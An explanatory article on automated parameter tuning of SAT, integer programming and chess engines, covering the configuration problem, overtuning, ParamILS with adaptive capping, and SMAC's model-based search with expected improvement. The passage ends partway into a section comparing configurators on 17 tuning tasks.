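# Automated parameter tuning of SAT solvers, integer programming solvers and chess engines

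## What solver and engine parameters are, and what it means to tune them

Automated parameter tuning, also called algorithm configuration, is the use of one program to find good settings for another. Solvers for hard logic and planning problems, and programs that play chess, have dozens or hundreds of *parameters*, adjustable values that govern how they search. A *configuration* assigns a value to every parameter, and the *default configuration* is the one used when the user sets nothing. A *configurator* looks for a better configuration by running the program being tuned, called the *target solver*, many times and comparing the results. A solver's parameters mostly affect how quickly it finds an answer, not which answers are correct. A chess engine's parameters affect how well it plays.

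### SAT solvers, integer programming solvers and chess engines

A SAT solver decides whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as verifying hardware and software. The formula is a list of *clauses*, and at least one of the alternatives in each clause must hold. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example: (x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3) and (not x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3). If the solver tries x2 = false, the last clause forces x3 to be true, the third forces x1 to be false, and all four clauses hold. On larger formulas, a guess often leads to a conflict, which is a clause with no alternative left. Modern solvers then analyse which assignments led to the conflict and add a "learned" clause that rules out that combination. They also restart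 frequently, dropping all current guesses but keeping the learned clauses, which gets them out of unproductive parts of the search.

How often a solver restarts is a parameter. Debian's *KISSAT(1)*, the manual page for the SAT solver Kissat, lists a base restart interval with a default of 1 and a range from 1 to 10,000. With a larger value, the solver follows one line of guesses for longer before abandoning it. Kissat's preset for formulas that probably have a solution raises the interval to 50 and changes one other setting. The January 2025 version has about 160 such options, a few of which only control logging.

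A mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver minimises or maximises a quantity such as cost, subject to constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent whether to build a warehouse. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from a company that sells a MIP solver, explains the standard method, branch-and-bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the easier problem that remains, the *relaxation*. If a variable x that must be whole comes out as 5.7, the solver splits the problem into two, one with x ≤ 5 and one with x ≥ 6, and repeats the process on each. When minimising cost, the best whole-number solution so far gives an upper limit on the optimum, and the relaxations of the open branches give a lower limit, the *best bound*. Once the two limits meet, the solver has proved its solution optimal. Three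 other techniques speed this up: presolve, which simplifies the problem first; cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones; and heuristics, which are quick attempts to find a good solution, for instance by rounding.

Gurobi's parameter for that last technique is called Heuristics. According to Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, it sets the fraction of the runtime that the solver aims to spend on heuristics, between 0 and 1, with a default of 0.05. A higher value yields more and better solutions but slows progress in the best bound. A high value may therefore suit someone who needs a decent delivery schedule in ten minutes better than someone who needs a proof of optimality.

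A chess engine has two main parts. The search works through moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores the positions the search reaches. Nearly all strong engines of the classical type use alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move, and add riskier shortcuts such as futility pruning. *General terms*, a glossary for the open-source engine Stockfish, describes futility pruning as ignoring quiet moves (roughly, those that capture nothing) in positions whose evaluation is below "alpha" by some margin, where alpha is the score that the side to move can already secure elsewhere. That margin is a parameter. With a narrower margin, the engine discards more moves and looks further ahead in the same time, but it more often discards a quiet move that would have won the game. Stockfish's code calculates the margin from the search depth and whether the position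 has been improving, so this one rule has several adjustable constants.

The evaluation function has its own parameters, such as the value of a knight in pawns. Stockfish's older evaluation combined chess concepts that experts had written by hand and then tuned. In August 2020, the project added a neural network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation in 2024.

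### Why people set the values by hand

For a long time, developers chose their solvers' defaults themselves. *ParamILS* (Hutter, Hoos and colleagues, 2009), the main paper on an early general-purpose configurator, describes the usual procedure, in which developers start from some configuration, change one value at a time, keep whatever helps, and stop when no single change helps. The developer of SPEAR, a SAT solver with 26 parameters, spent about a week tuning it manually. ILOG, which then sold the MIP solver CPLEX, put substantial effort into finding defaults that would suit a wide variety of models. Gurobi selects its defaults through experiments on thousands of customer models.

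Hand tuning persisted partly because standard optimisation methods suit the task badly. No formula connects a restart interval to a runtime, so the only way to learn what a value does is to run the solver. The runs are noisy, and many parameters are choices between methods rather than numbers. Automatic tools existed before the late 2000s, but they were limited in scale. Hutter and colleagues recount that CALIBRA could handle at most five parameters, and that the published experiments with F-Race involved only around 1,200 configurations.

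Real solvers have far more configurations than that. CPLEX 10 had 159 parameters, of which about 80 affected the search. Hutter and colleagues selected 63 of these, allowed each only a handful of values, and still had 1.38 × 10^37 distinct configurations. A billion computers, each testing one configuration per second, would need about 4 × 10^20 years to test them all. *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2017), which describes a competition whose organisers tuned every solver before scoring it, reports 241 parameters and some 10^974 configurations for the SAT solver Lingeling. A version with a coarser choice of values had 10^136. Testing every configuration is infeasible, and changing one value at a time can miss a pair of changes that help only in combination.

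### The configuration problem

The 2009 paper by Hutter and colleagues gives the task an exact form. An instance, in what follows, is one concrete problem given to a solver. The configuration problem has six ingredients:

- A, the target solver;
- Θ, the space of all its allowed configurations, with θ for a single one;
- D, a probability distribution over instances;
- κmax, the *cutoff time*, after which a run stops and counts as unsolved;
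- o, the observed cost of a run, for example its runtime;
- m, a statistic that condenses many costs into one number, usually the mean.

Draw an instance at random from D, run A on it with configuration θ, and stop at κmax if there is no answer by then. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of costs, O(θ). The quality of a configuration, and the best configuration θ*, are then

c(θ) = m(O(θ))

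θ* ∈ arg min c(θ), over all θ in Θ.

If the measure is mean runtime, c(θ) is the expected runtime on instances drawn from D. A configurator estimates c(θ) by averaging over the N runs it has made with θ, and it has a limited budget for runs. Testing each configuration on more instances makes the averages more reliable but leaves time for fewer configurations. A longer cutoff also leaves time for fewer configurations. The configurator keeps track of the *incumbent*, the best configuration it has found so far.

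The same scheme applies to a chess engine if an instance is a game from a given opening against a given opponent, and the cost is the share of points the engine fails to score.

### PAR-10 and Elo

Runs that hit the cutoff time make a plain average misleading, because their true runtime is unknown. The usual remedy is to penalise them. *PAR-10* (penalised average runtime) counts an unsolved run as ten times the cutoff time, and PAR-2 counts it as twice. Suppose the cutoff is 300 seconds, as in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge, and there are ten instances. Configuration X solves nine of them in 20 seconds each and fails on the tenth, while configuration Y solves all ten in 100 seconds each. If the failure counts as 300 seconds, X averages 48 seconds and looks twice as fast as Y. X is still ahead under PAR-2, with an average of 78 seconds, but under PAR-10 its average is (9 × 20 + 3,000)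 / 10 = 318 seconds, more than three times Y's.

The penalty therefore favours configurations that solve every instance over those that solve most instances quickly. Hutter and colleagues preferred this because, when they minimised the median runtime instead, they got configurations that timed out on a large minority of instances. The penalty also means a few timeouts can dominate the ratio of two PAR-10 scores, so that ratio is not a speedup in the ordinary sense.

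For chess engines the thinking time is fixed, and what varies is the result. The *time control* states how much time each side gets, for example 10 seconds plus 0.1 second per move. Strength is a rating on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

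E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The Stockfish project reports a gain of up to 44 Elo for version 19 over version 18. With d = 44, the formula gives E = 0.563, or about 56 points out of 100 games. A single improvement typically gains much less than a whole release. For d = 2, E is 0.5029, and chance can easily hide such a small advantage. If half the games are drawn, it takes about 60,000 games for a 2 Elo advantage to equal two standard errors. This agrees with Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*, which says that separating close opponents can take up to several tens of thousands of games. Programmers used to rely on small sets of test positions instead, but success on those does not necessarily carry over to play against other opponents.

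### Overtuning

When a configurator compares thousands of configurations on the same instances, the winner will have done well partly by luck, so its score on those instances overstates how well it performs in general. Researchers normally guard against this by dividing the instances into two sets. They run the configurator only on the *training instances*, then judge its final choice on *test instances* not used in the search. *Overtuning* means finding settings that do well on the training instances, or under the conditions of the tuning runs, but not on other instances or under other conditions.

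Hutter and colleagues tested a version of their configurator that evaluated each configuration with a single run. On a set of graph-colouring problems, it selected a configuration for the SAT solver SAPS that did worse than the default on the test instances. A less obvious failure occurred when they tuned CPLEX on a family of quadratic programs with a cutoff of 300 seconds. The tuned configuration generalised to unseen instances with the same cutoff, reducing the number of timeouts from 305 to 150, but it did not generalise to a longer cutoff. When they allowed each run an hour, the default solved every instance and the tuned configuration failed on 21.

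Chess engines have the same weakness with time controls, because most tuning games are very fast. Stockfish's developers note in the code that the values of certain search constants suit games of 180 seconds plus 1.8 seconds per move or longer, and that anyone who changes them must test at such time controls. Organisers and vendors mostly counter overtuning by using many instances or runs. Every benchmark set in the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge had at least 250 training and 250 test instances, and Gurobi advises its customers to tune on several representative models and with several random seeds.

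### Defaults for everyone, settings for one family, settings for one instance

The possible gain from tuning depends heavily on whether the distribution D in the formal problem is wide or narrow. Hutter and colleagues report tuning SPEAR for both cases. They first tuned it for industrial SAT problems in general, using instances from earlier competitions. In the first round of the 2007 SAT competition, the hand-made default solved 82 instances and came 17th, a tuned version solved 93 and came 8th, and a further tuned version solved 99 and came 5th. SPEAR's developer had generated a set of software verification problems and designed the solver for them, but the general tuning still made it 20 times faster on that set. It made SPEAR 1.3 times faster on a set of hardware verification problems. They then tuned SPEAR separately for each *instance family*, a set of instances with the same origin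 or generator. This raised the speedup to more than 500 times on the software verification problems and 4.5 times on the hardware verification problems.

Gains of that size do not carry over to different models. Gurobi does not expect parameters tuned for one type of model to beat its defaults on others, and advises users to retune, or at least check their settings against the defaults, when their data change significantly or they install a new version. Family tuning is worthwhile for someone who solves the same kind of problem every day with new data.

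Tuning for a single instance is odder, because the answer is known as soon as one run in the tuning search solves the instance. Still, Hutter and colleagues mention a 1999 study in which researchers searched for a separate configuration for each of 12 exam-timetabling problems. Choosing the settings from features of the instance takes less computation, because it doesn't require a new search each time. Default configurations already do some of this. For example, Gurobi's solver makes several algorithmic choices automatically based on the structure of the model.

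Tuning the defaults matters most for measuring progress. The SAT competitions run every solver with a single default configuration per track, so their results never show a 500-fold gain from tuning a solver to one family of verification problems. They do reflect better defaults, combined with everything else that changed. Elo figures for chess engines also combine tuning with *structural changes*, which alter what the program does. For example, a programmer makes a structural change by adding futility pruning to an engine, and may later tune its margin by playing thousands of games. Both make the next release stronger, and its Elo figure does not separate their effects.

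Hutter and colleagues raised the same difficulty about comparisons between rival algorithms, where one may win because it is fundamentally better or because its developers tuned it more successfully. Removing the effect of faster computers doesn't resolve this. Fichte and colleagues describe a contest between 20-year-old SAT solvers on new machines and modern solvers on 20-year-old machines, in which algorithmic progress outweighed hardware. But "algorithmic progress" there includes every difference between the old and new programs, including restart intervals. When a new version is faster or stronger, how much of the gain comes from values that a search found, and how much from structural changes?

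## Configuring solvers by local search: ParamILS

Tuning by hand, one parameter at a time, is a *local search*. It changes the configuration in small steps until it reaches a *local optimum*, a configuration that no single change improves, though a combination of changes might. In *Automatic Algorithm Configuration based on Local Search* (2007), Hutter, Hoos and Stützle automated this procedure and added ways to escape local optima. Their program, ParamILS, is named after *iterated local search*, an existing optimisation method that jumps a short distance from each local optimum and searches again from there.

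### How the search moves

ParamILS needs a finite list of values for every parameter, so the user first reduces each numerical range to a handful of values. Two configurations are *neighbours* if they differ in exactly one parameter. With the published settings, the search works as follows:

1. ParamILS compares the default configuration with 10 random ones and starts from the best.
2. It tries the neighbours of the current configuration in random order and moves to the first one that performs at least as well. It repeats this from each new configuration until no neighbour qualifies, which means that it has reached a local optimum.
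3. It makes three random moves, each to a neighbour, without checking whether they help. This is the *perturbation*.
4. From there it repeats the local search of step 2 and reaches a local optimum again, possibly the same one.
5. If this local optimum performs at least as well as the previous one, the search continues from it. Otherwise the search goes back to the previous one.
6. With probability 0.01, the search abandons its position and continues from a random configuration. In either case it returns to step 3.

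When the time budget runs out, ParamILS returns the incumbent. It stores the incumbent separately from its current position, so a restart cannot lose a good result.

Each configuration has few neighbours even when the space is large. SAPS, a SAT solver with four parameters, had seven allowed values for each in the published tests. That makes 2,401 configurations, but each one has only 24 neighbours. ParamILS also saves effort by ignoring neighbours that differ only in a parameter with no current effect. This can happen with *conditional* parameters, which matter only when another parameter has a certain value. The SAT solver SAT4J, for example, offers six ways of learning clauses, three of which have an extra parameter. In SPEAR, nine of the 26 parameters are conditional, and counting equivalent configurations only once reduces the space from 3.7 × 10^18 configurations to 8.34 × 10^17.

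One weakness of the scheme is that it ignores the order of numerical values. If the list for a restart interval contains 50, 60 and 10,000, the scheme treats 60 and 10,000 as equally close to 50.

The settings of 10 random configurations, three random moves and a restart probability of 0.01 came from a little manual experimentation, and in 2007 Hutter and colleagues called them "somewhat arbitrary". Hutter's doctoral thesis, *Automated Configuration of Algorithms for Solving Hard Computational Problems* (2009), used one copy of ParamILS to tune another. There were 240 possible combinations of settings, and evaluating each one took 100 one-hour configuration runs. After about 500 days of processor time, the search had evaluated 81 combinations. The best did slightly better than the original settings on four of five tasks and slightly worse on the fifth, but none of the differences was statistically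 significant. The exact settings therefore seem to matter little, although one-hour runs may not show what works best in longer ones.

### BasicILS: the same number of runs for every configuration

The steps above do not specify how to decide which of two configurations performs better. The simplest version, BasicILS(N), runs both on the same N training instances, so that neither wins merely because it got easier instances, and compares their mean runtimes. If the target solver makes random choices, BasicILS also uses the same random seeds for both.

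The user has to choose N, and both small and large values cause trouble. With N = 1 the search moves quickly but its judgements are mostly luck. The 2007 paper by Hutter and colleagues includes a calculation of how misleading the results can be. Suppose that a configurator tests n configurations with one run each, that they are all equally good, and that their runtimes follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. This distribution is often a fair description of randomised solvers. The shortest of the n runtimes then has an expected value of

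μ / n.

If 200 configurations all have a true mean runtime of 10 seconds, the winner appears to need about 0.05 seconds but will average 10 seconds on new instances. A larger N, the number of runs per configuration, reduces this error but leaves time to test fewer configurations.

The best value of N differs from task to task. Hutter recorded the runtimes of 1,000 configurations on several sets of instances, then used the records to work out which configuration a simple search would have chosen with different values of N. For SPEAR on hardware verification problems, a single training instance was best when the total budget was below 3,000 seconds. Ten instances were best from 3,000 to about 70,000 seconds, and using more was worthwhile only with larger budgets. On a very mixed set of integer programming problems, even 70 training instances were too few, and the search chose a configuration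 worse than the default.

### FocusedILS: more runs for better configurations

FocusedILS, the second version of ParamILS, removes the need to choose N. It gives poor configurations very few runs and promising ones many, using a rule that Hutter and colleagues call *domination*. Let N(θ) be the number of runs that the configurator has made with configuration θ, and let ĉ_k(θ) be the mean cost over the first k of them. Then θ1 dominates θ2 if

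N(θ1) ≥ N(θ2) and ĉ_N(θ2)(θ1) ≤ ĉ_N(θ2)(θ2).

One configuration dominates another if it has had at least as many runs and does at least as well on the instances that both have attempted. When FocusedILS compares two configurations, it keeps adding runs to the one with fewer until one dominates the other.

Suppose the current configuration has had eight runs and a new neighbour has had none. FocusedILS runs the neighbour on the first instance. If the neighbour takes 3 seconds and the current configuration took 2, the current configuration dominates and the neighbour is rejected after one run. If the neighbour takes 1 second, neither dominates, because the neighbour is faster but has had fewer runs. FocusedILS then runs it on the second instance, compares the means over both instances, and so on. The neighbour replaces the current configuration only if its mean is still lower or equal after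 eight runs.

A configuration that wins in this way gets *bonus runs*, roughly one for each configuration evaluated since the last improvement. If the search rejected 40 neighbours before this win, the winner gets about 40 more runs. The next challenger then has to match it on about 48 instances instead of eight, so a configuration that won by luck is unlikely to stay the winner for long.

In one early test, Hutter, Hoos and Stützle tuned SAPS on a single easy instance, repeating the whole search 100 times with each method. At the start, FocusedILS improved about as quickly as BasicILS(1), which soon began to overtune. FocusedILS was ahead of BasicILS(10) and BasicILS(100) throughout.

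### The convergence theorem

FocusedILS was the first configurator with a proof that it eventually finds the best configuration. The theorem states that the probability of finding the optimal configuration θ* approaches one as the number of iterations goes to infinity. An iteration here is one pass through steps 3 to 6. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The number of configurations is finite.
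- The probability of a random restart is above zero.
- The cost estimate is *consistent*, which means that with enough runs ĉ_N(θ) comes arbitrarily close to the true cost c(θ).

The proof has two parts. In every iteration, a random restart lands on any given configuration with probability at least

p_restart / |Θ|,

where |Θ| is the number of configurations. This is tiny but above zero, so over unlimited time every configuration gets an unlimited number of runs. Now take two configurations with true costs c1 < c2, and consider the midpoint between these costs. The configurator can prefer the worse one only if at least one of the two estimates is on the wrong side of the midpoint. As the runs accumulate, the probability of this goes to zero, so in the end the search visits the best configuration and prefers it to all others.

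The assumption of consistency usually fails in practice because users have limited training instances. If there are 1,000, further runs only give a more precise estimate of mean performance on those 1,000. The search converges on the best configuration for the training set, which may not be the best for the distribution D that the instances came from. The 2007 paper presented FocusedILS as provably free of overtuning, but the 2009 paper by Hutter and colleagues added this qualification and advised users to make the training set as large and representative as possible.

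The theorem also gives no useful indication of how long the search takes. For SPEAR, with 8.34 × 10^17 configurations and a restart probability of 0.01, the restarts alone would land on a particular configuration about once in 8 × 10^19 iterations. In five-hour tests on SPEAR, FocusedILS averaged between 37 and 213 iterations, depending on the instances and the version. Hutter points out that essentially the same proof would cover a program that cycles through all configurations forever, which nobody would expect to work well.

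Results about time came a decade later and covered much simpler cases. *On the Impact of the Cutoff Time on the Performance of Algorithm Configurators* (2019) analyses a basic tuner called ParamRLS. The tuner sets a single parameter k, the number of bits that a search algorithm flips in each step. On the toy problem OneMax, where the goal is to turn all n bits of a string into ones, one version of the tuner identifies the best value, k = 1, with any cutoff time above 4n. For solvers with dozens of parameters, the evidence that ParamILS works is still experimental.

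### Adaptive capping

Without further precautions, a configurator spends most of its time on bad configurations because their runs are long. The 2009 version of ParamILS reduces this time with *adaptive capping*, which stops a run as soon as its outcome can no longer affect the search.

Suppose that one configuration solves 100 instances in 10 seconds in total, a mean of 0.1 seconds, and that a rival would need 100 seconds for the first instance alone. Once the rival has run for slightly more than 10 seconds on that instance, its mean over the 100 instances must exceed 0.1 seconds, even if it could solve the other 99 in no time. ParamILS can stop it there and save the remaining 90 seconds, as well as 99 further runs. In general, if the rival has to beat a mean runtime of b over N instances and has already used t seconds, ParamILS sets the cutoff for its next run to

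min(κmax, N·b − t).

*Trajectory-preserving capping* applies this rule only to the two configurations being compared. It never changes which one wins, so the search follows the same path but gets further in the same time. In the tests on SAPS and graph colouring, BasicILS(100) completed 12 iterations in five hours with capping and 3 without it. Capping improved the average result on each of five tuning tasks, and the improvement was significant on four.

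This form of capping is weak just after a perturbation, when the search may be at a very slow configuration. If this configuration needs 500 seconds for the 100 instances and the incumbent needs 10, each neighbour can still run for up to 500 seconds before ParamILS rejects it. *Aggressive capping* also stops any evaluation whose total time exceeds the incumbent's total multiplied by a set factor, the *bound multiplier*. The published value is 2, so the limit in this example is 20 seconds. If both configurations in a comparison reach the limit, the one that has solved more instances wins, and a tie generally goes to the new one. These decisions may differ from those based on complete runs, so aggressive capping can change the path of the search.

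When BasicILS tuned SAPS for graph colouring, aggressive capping increased the number of iterations from 12 to 219 and significantly improved the results. It made no significant difference to BasicILS's results on the other four tasks. FocusedILS gained less from capping, probably because it already rejects most bad configurations after a few runs. On the same graph colouring task, it completed 121 iterations without capping, 166 with trajectory-preserving capping and 244 with aggressive capping. Capping helped it find good configurations sooner but did not significantly improve its final results.

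The aggressive form can also ruin a search. In one experiment on the integer programming solver CPLEX, an early configuration solved the first training instance in 0.84 seconds. Every other configuration that FocusedILS tried timed out because it could not solve this instance within twice that time. After two days FocusedILS returned the early configuration, which then failed on every test instance. The other nine searches used the same training instances in different orders, and all found configurations with mean runtimes below two seconds.

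These tests may understate the value of capping because most used a cutoff time of only five seconds, which already limits how much time a bad configuration can waste. According to the University of British Columbia's ParamILS project page, capping often reduces configuration time by several orders of magnitude when the cutoff is hours long.

### Results on SAPS and SPEAR

In their main tests, Hutter and colleagues used two kinds of SAT solver. SPEAR searches systematically and can prove that a formula has no solution. SAPS starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time, guided by weights on the clauses, so it can find solutions but cannot prove that none exist. They ran each solver on two sets of problems encoded as SAT. In the QCP set, the task is to complete a partly filled grid so that no symbol repeats in a row or column. In the SWGCP set, the task is to colour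 the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes share a colour.

Each set contained 1,000 training and 1,000 test instances, and those for SAPS all had solutions. The researchers ran every configurator 25 times on each task, each time with five hours of solver runtime and a different selection of training instances. The cutoff time was five seconds, so under PAR-10 an unsolved instance counted as 50 seconds. Both configurators used aggressive capping. The table shows PAR-10 on the test instances, in seconds. The last column shows only the FocusedILS run that did best on its training instances.

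| Solver and instance set | Default | BasicILS(100), mean of 25 runs | FocusedILS, mean of 25 runs | FocusedILS, best run in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, SWGCP | 20.41 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| SAPS, QCP | 12.97 | 4.86 | 4.70 | 4.29 |
| SPEAR, SWGCP | 9.74 | 8.05 | 8.30 | 6.6 |
| SPEAR, QCP | 2.65 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.21 |

Both configurators beat the default on every task, but by very different margins. The short cutoff limits how large a speedup can be measured, so the researchers also compared the default with the configuration in the last column at a cutoff of one hour. On SWGCP, the default version of SAPS failed to solve 499 of the 1,000 test instances, while the tuned version solved them all. On the instances that both solved, the mean runtime fell from 531 seconds to 0.15 seconds, a speedup of about 3,540 times. On QCP, SAPS became 416 times faster and SPEAR 11 times faster.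 On SWGCP, SPEAR became only about twice as fast, going from 33 to 17 seconds.

The speedup for SAPS depends as much on its default as on ParamILS. Its developers had spent about a week choosing the default on well-known benchmark instances, and they had left one of the four parameters fixed. By 2009 two of them, Hutter and Hoos, had more experience with the solver, and the team used that experience to pick promising ranges for ParamILS to search. ParamILS started from the middle of those ranges instead of from the old default, so some of the speedup came from human knowledge about where to look. For SPEAR, the team chose bounds that seemed reasonable and started from the developer's hand-made default.

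In the 2007 paper, Hutter and colleagues compared ParamILS with CALIBRA, which handles at most five parameters, repeating every search 25 times. For SAPS on a more uniform set of graph-colouring problems, the median runtime on test instances was 5.60 seconds with the default, 0.053 with CALIBRA and 0.043 with FocusedILS. On a single grid-completion instance, the two tuners performed almost equally well. CALIBRA could not tune SAT4J because that solver has 11 parameters, some of which are choices between methods. FocusedILS reduced SAT4J's median runtime from 7.02 seconds to 0.65. The advantage of ParamILS was modest on tuning problems small enough for both, and its main contribution was handling larger ones.

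### Which parts of the method mattered

FocusedILS did not always beat the simpler BasicILS. Without capping, it was significantly better than BasicILS(100) on both SAPS tasks, reaching 0.32 seconds against 0.59 on SWGCP and 4.69 against 4.87 on QCP. On both SPEAR tasks it was slightly worse, with 8.40 seconds against 8.13 on SWGCP and 1.35 against 1.32 on QCP, though neither difference was significant. The researchers attribute this to the instances varying a great deal for SPEAR. FocusedILS often rejects a configuration after one or two runs, which is risky when different configurations work best on different instances. Once both methods had capping, BasicILS caught up on SAPS and SWGCP, as the table shows.

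Hutter and colleagues compared BasicILS with a plain local search that stops at its first local optimum. BasicILS did significantly better on three of the five tasks. For SAPS on SWGCP, for example, it achieved 0.38 seconds against 0.50, measured on the training instances. On the other two tasks, SPEAR on SWGCP and a CPLEX task, none of the 25 searches reached a first local optimum within five hours, so the perturbations never began. On those tasks, ParamILS in effect did what a developer does by hand, but with many more runs and fixed rules for comparing them.

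Random search, an even simpler method, draws configurations at random, tests each on 100 training instances and keeps the best. Without capping, it cut the runtime of SAPS on SWGCP from 19.93 seconds to 0.46 on the training instances after testing only about 60 configurations. So trying a few dozen random configurations within the chosen ranges was enough to get nearly all of the improvement on this task.

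Capping then closed much of the remaining gap between random search and BasicILS. Random search benefits the most from it, because it compares every new configuration directly with the incumbent and so always has the tightest possible limit. Hutter gives these results with capping, as PAR-10 in seconds on the training instances:

| Solver and instance set | Random search | BasicILS(100) | Is the difference significant? |
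|---|---|---|---|
| SAPS, SWGCP | 0.215 | 0.214 | no |
| SAPS, QCP | 3.48 | 3.02 | yes |
| SPEAR, SWGCP | 6.70 | 6.65 | no |
| SPEAR, QCP | 0.45 | 0.36 | no |

Random search tied with BasicILS on the first task because SAPS has only 2,401 configurations. With capping, random search tested about 2,000 in five hours, enough to cover more than half of the space even with repeats. This doesn't explain the results for SPEAR, where random search tried a negligible fraction of the configurations and still came within 1% of BasicILS on SWGCP. Either good configurations must have been fairly common there, or both methods were far from the best one. BasicILS kept a clear lead for SAPS on QCP and on the CPLEX task, where it reached 0.47 seconds against 0.73 for random search.

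These comparisons suggest that most of the gain over a hand-made default came from automatically testing many configurations on the right kind of instances, and that the choice of search method was often less important. Cleverer methods matter more when the configuration space is large, runs are slow and good configurations are rare.

Two runs of ParamILS on the same task can also, by chance, end with very different configurations, so its developers normally start 10 or 25 searches in parallel and keep the configuration with the best training result. In the tests above, 25 searches of five hours each took 125 hours of solver runtime per task. A later study described on the project page at UBC found that four parallel searches reached a given quality more than four times as fast as a single one, and that 16 were close to 16 times as fast in several cases.

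ParamILS evaluates each configuration using only the runs made with that configuration. If five configurations with a short restart interval have all been slow, it does not use those results to predict the speed of a sixth with a short interval. SMAC, a later configurator, uses the results of all earlier runs to predict which untested configurations are worth trying.

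## Configuring solvers with a performance model: SMAC

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown introduced SMAC (Sequential Model-based Algorithm Configuration) in *Sequential Model-Based Optimization for General Algorithm Configuration* (2011). Earlier tuners that used a predictive model could set only numerical parameters, and only for a single instance. SMAC can also choose between methods and tune for a whole set of instances. Unlike ParamILS, it can try any value in a numerical range.

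### The loop

SMAC begins with one run of the default configuration on a random instance. It then repeats three steps until the time budget runs out:

1. It fits a model to all the runs so far. For any configuration, the model gives a predicted runtime and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is.
2. It uses the model to draw up a list of promising configurations.
3. It races configurations from the list against the incumbent. This means running them on instances that the incumbent has already attempted and dropping each one as soon as it falls behind. The new results go into the next model.

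Step 3 lasts at least as long as steps 1 and 2 together, so the modelling takes at most about half of the budget.

The model is a *random forest*, a collection of regression trees. A regression tree divides the runs into groups by simple tests. One test might separate runs with a restart interval of at most 50 from all others, and the next might divide the first group by the method for choosing variables. The tree's prediction for a new configuration is the mean runtime of the group it falls into. SMAC builds ten trees, each from a different random resample of the runs. It averages their predictions and uses the variance among them to measure uncertainty.

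The trees use the logarithm of the runtime, because the runtimes of good and bad configurations often differ by orders of magnitude. SMAC converts the values back to seconds before it averages within a group, because averaging logarithms would understate the effect of occasional long runs. In an example from the extended version of the 2011 paper, ten runs take 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 seconds. Their mean is about 205 seconds, but the mean of their logarithms corresponds to only 45 seconds.

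Runtimes also depend on the instance, so the model takes *instance features* as inputs alongside the parameter values. Hutter and colleagues used 126 features for SAT formulas and 39 for integer programs. The SAT features include the numbers of variables and clauses, and the progress that SAPS makes on the formula in two seconds. The model can use the features to separate the effect of a hard instance from that of a bad configuration. To judge a configuration, SMAC predicts its runtime on every training instance and averages the predictions. Computing the features took an average of 30 seconds per SAT instance and 4.4 seconds per integer program. Users don't have to compute them for new instances, because SMAC returns a single configuration for all instances.

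### Expected improvement

A configuration can be worth testing because the model predicts a short runtime, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the true runtime might be much shorter. *Expected improvement* (EI) combines the two. It is the average number of seconds by which a configuration would beat the incumbent, counting any case where it fails to do so as zero. Let f_min be the incumbent's mean runtime, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation that the forest predicts for the logarithm of the candidate's runtime. Then

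EI(θ) = f_min · Φ(v) − e^(μ + σ²/2) · Φ(v − σ), with v = (ln f_min − μ) / σ,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose the incumbent takes 10 seconds. Candidate A has a predicted runtime of 9 seconds (μ = ln 9) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). Candidate B has a worse prediction, 12 seconds (μ = ln 12), but much more uncertainty (σ = 1). For A, v is 1.05, and for B it is −0.18. This gives

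EI(A) = 10 × 0.854 − 9.05 × 0.830 ≈ 1.03 seconds

EI(B) = 10 × 0.428 − 19.78 × 0.119 ≈ 1.93 seconds.

SMAC would test B first. A has an 85% chance of beating the incumbent, but its average gain when it does is only about 1.2 seconds. B has a 43% chance, and its average gain when it does is about 4.5 seconds. If σ for B were 0.5 instead of 1, B's expected improvement would be 0.94 seconds and SMAC would test A first.

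SMAC looks for configurations with a high EI using a local search much like that of ParamILS, but it relies on the model's predictions instead of running the solver. The search starts from the ten configurations with the highest EI among those already tested. SMAC adds 10,000 random configurations to the results and sorts the whole list by EI. During the race, it alternates between configurations from this list and new ones drawn at random. The random ones supply unbiased data for the next model. They also ensure that SMAC eventually finds the best configuration if the number of configurations is finite. The proof is essentially the one for FocusedILS, and it holds whatever model SMAC uses, so only experiments can show whether the forest helps.

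### Racing, with and without the model

Before each comparison, SMAC gives the incumbent one more run on a randomly chosen instance. Suppose the incumbent now has 21 runs. The challenger first runs on one of those 21 instances, then on two more, then four, then eight, and finally the remaining six. After each batch, SMAC compares the mean performance of the two configurations on the instances both have run on, and rejects the challenger if its mean is worse. A challenger that is still at least as good after all 21 becomes the incumbent. SMAC very often rejects a poor configuration after a single run.

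FocusedILS goes through the instances in a fixed order, and an unlucky order can spoil a whole search. SMAC picks a new random subset for every comparison.

Hutter and colleagues also built ROAR (Random Online Aggressive Racing) to find out how much the racing achieves by itself. ROAR races in the same way as SMAC but has no model and draws every challenger at random. Any difference between their results therefore comes from how they choose configurations.

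### Results on 17 tuning tasks

The 2011 paper compares SMAC and ROAR with FocusedILS and with GGA, a genetic algorithm, on 17 tasks. In 11 of them, the configurators tuned SAPS or SPEAR for a single SAT instance, with 30 minutes per search. The other six tasks used sets of instances and allowed five hours per search, and in two of these the configurators tuned 76 parameters of CPLEX. The researchers ran each configurator 25 times per task. Each solver run had a cutoff of five seconds, and an unsolved run counted as five seconds because GGA did not support PAR-10.

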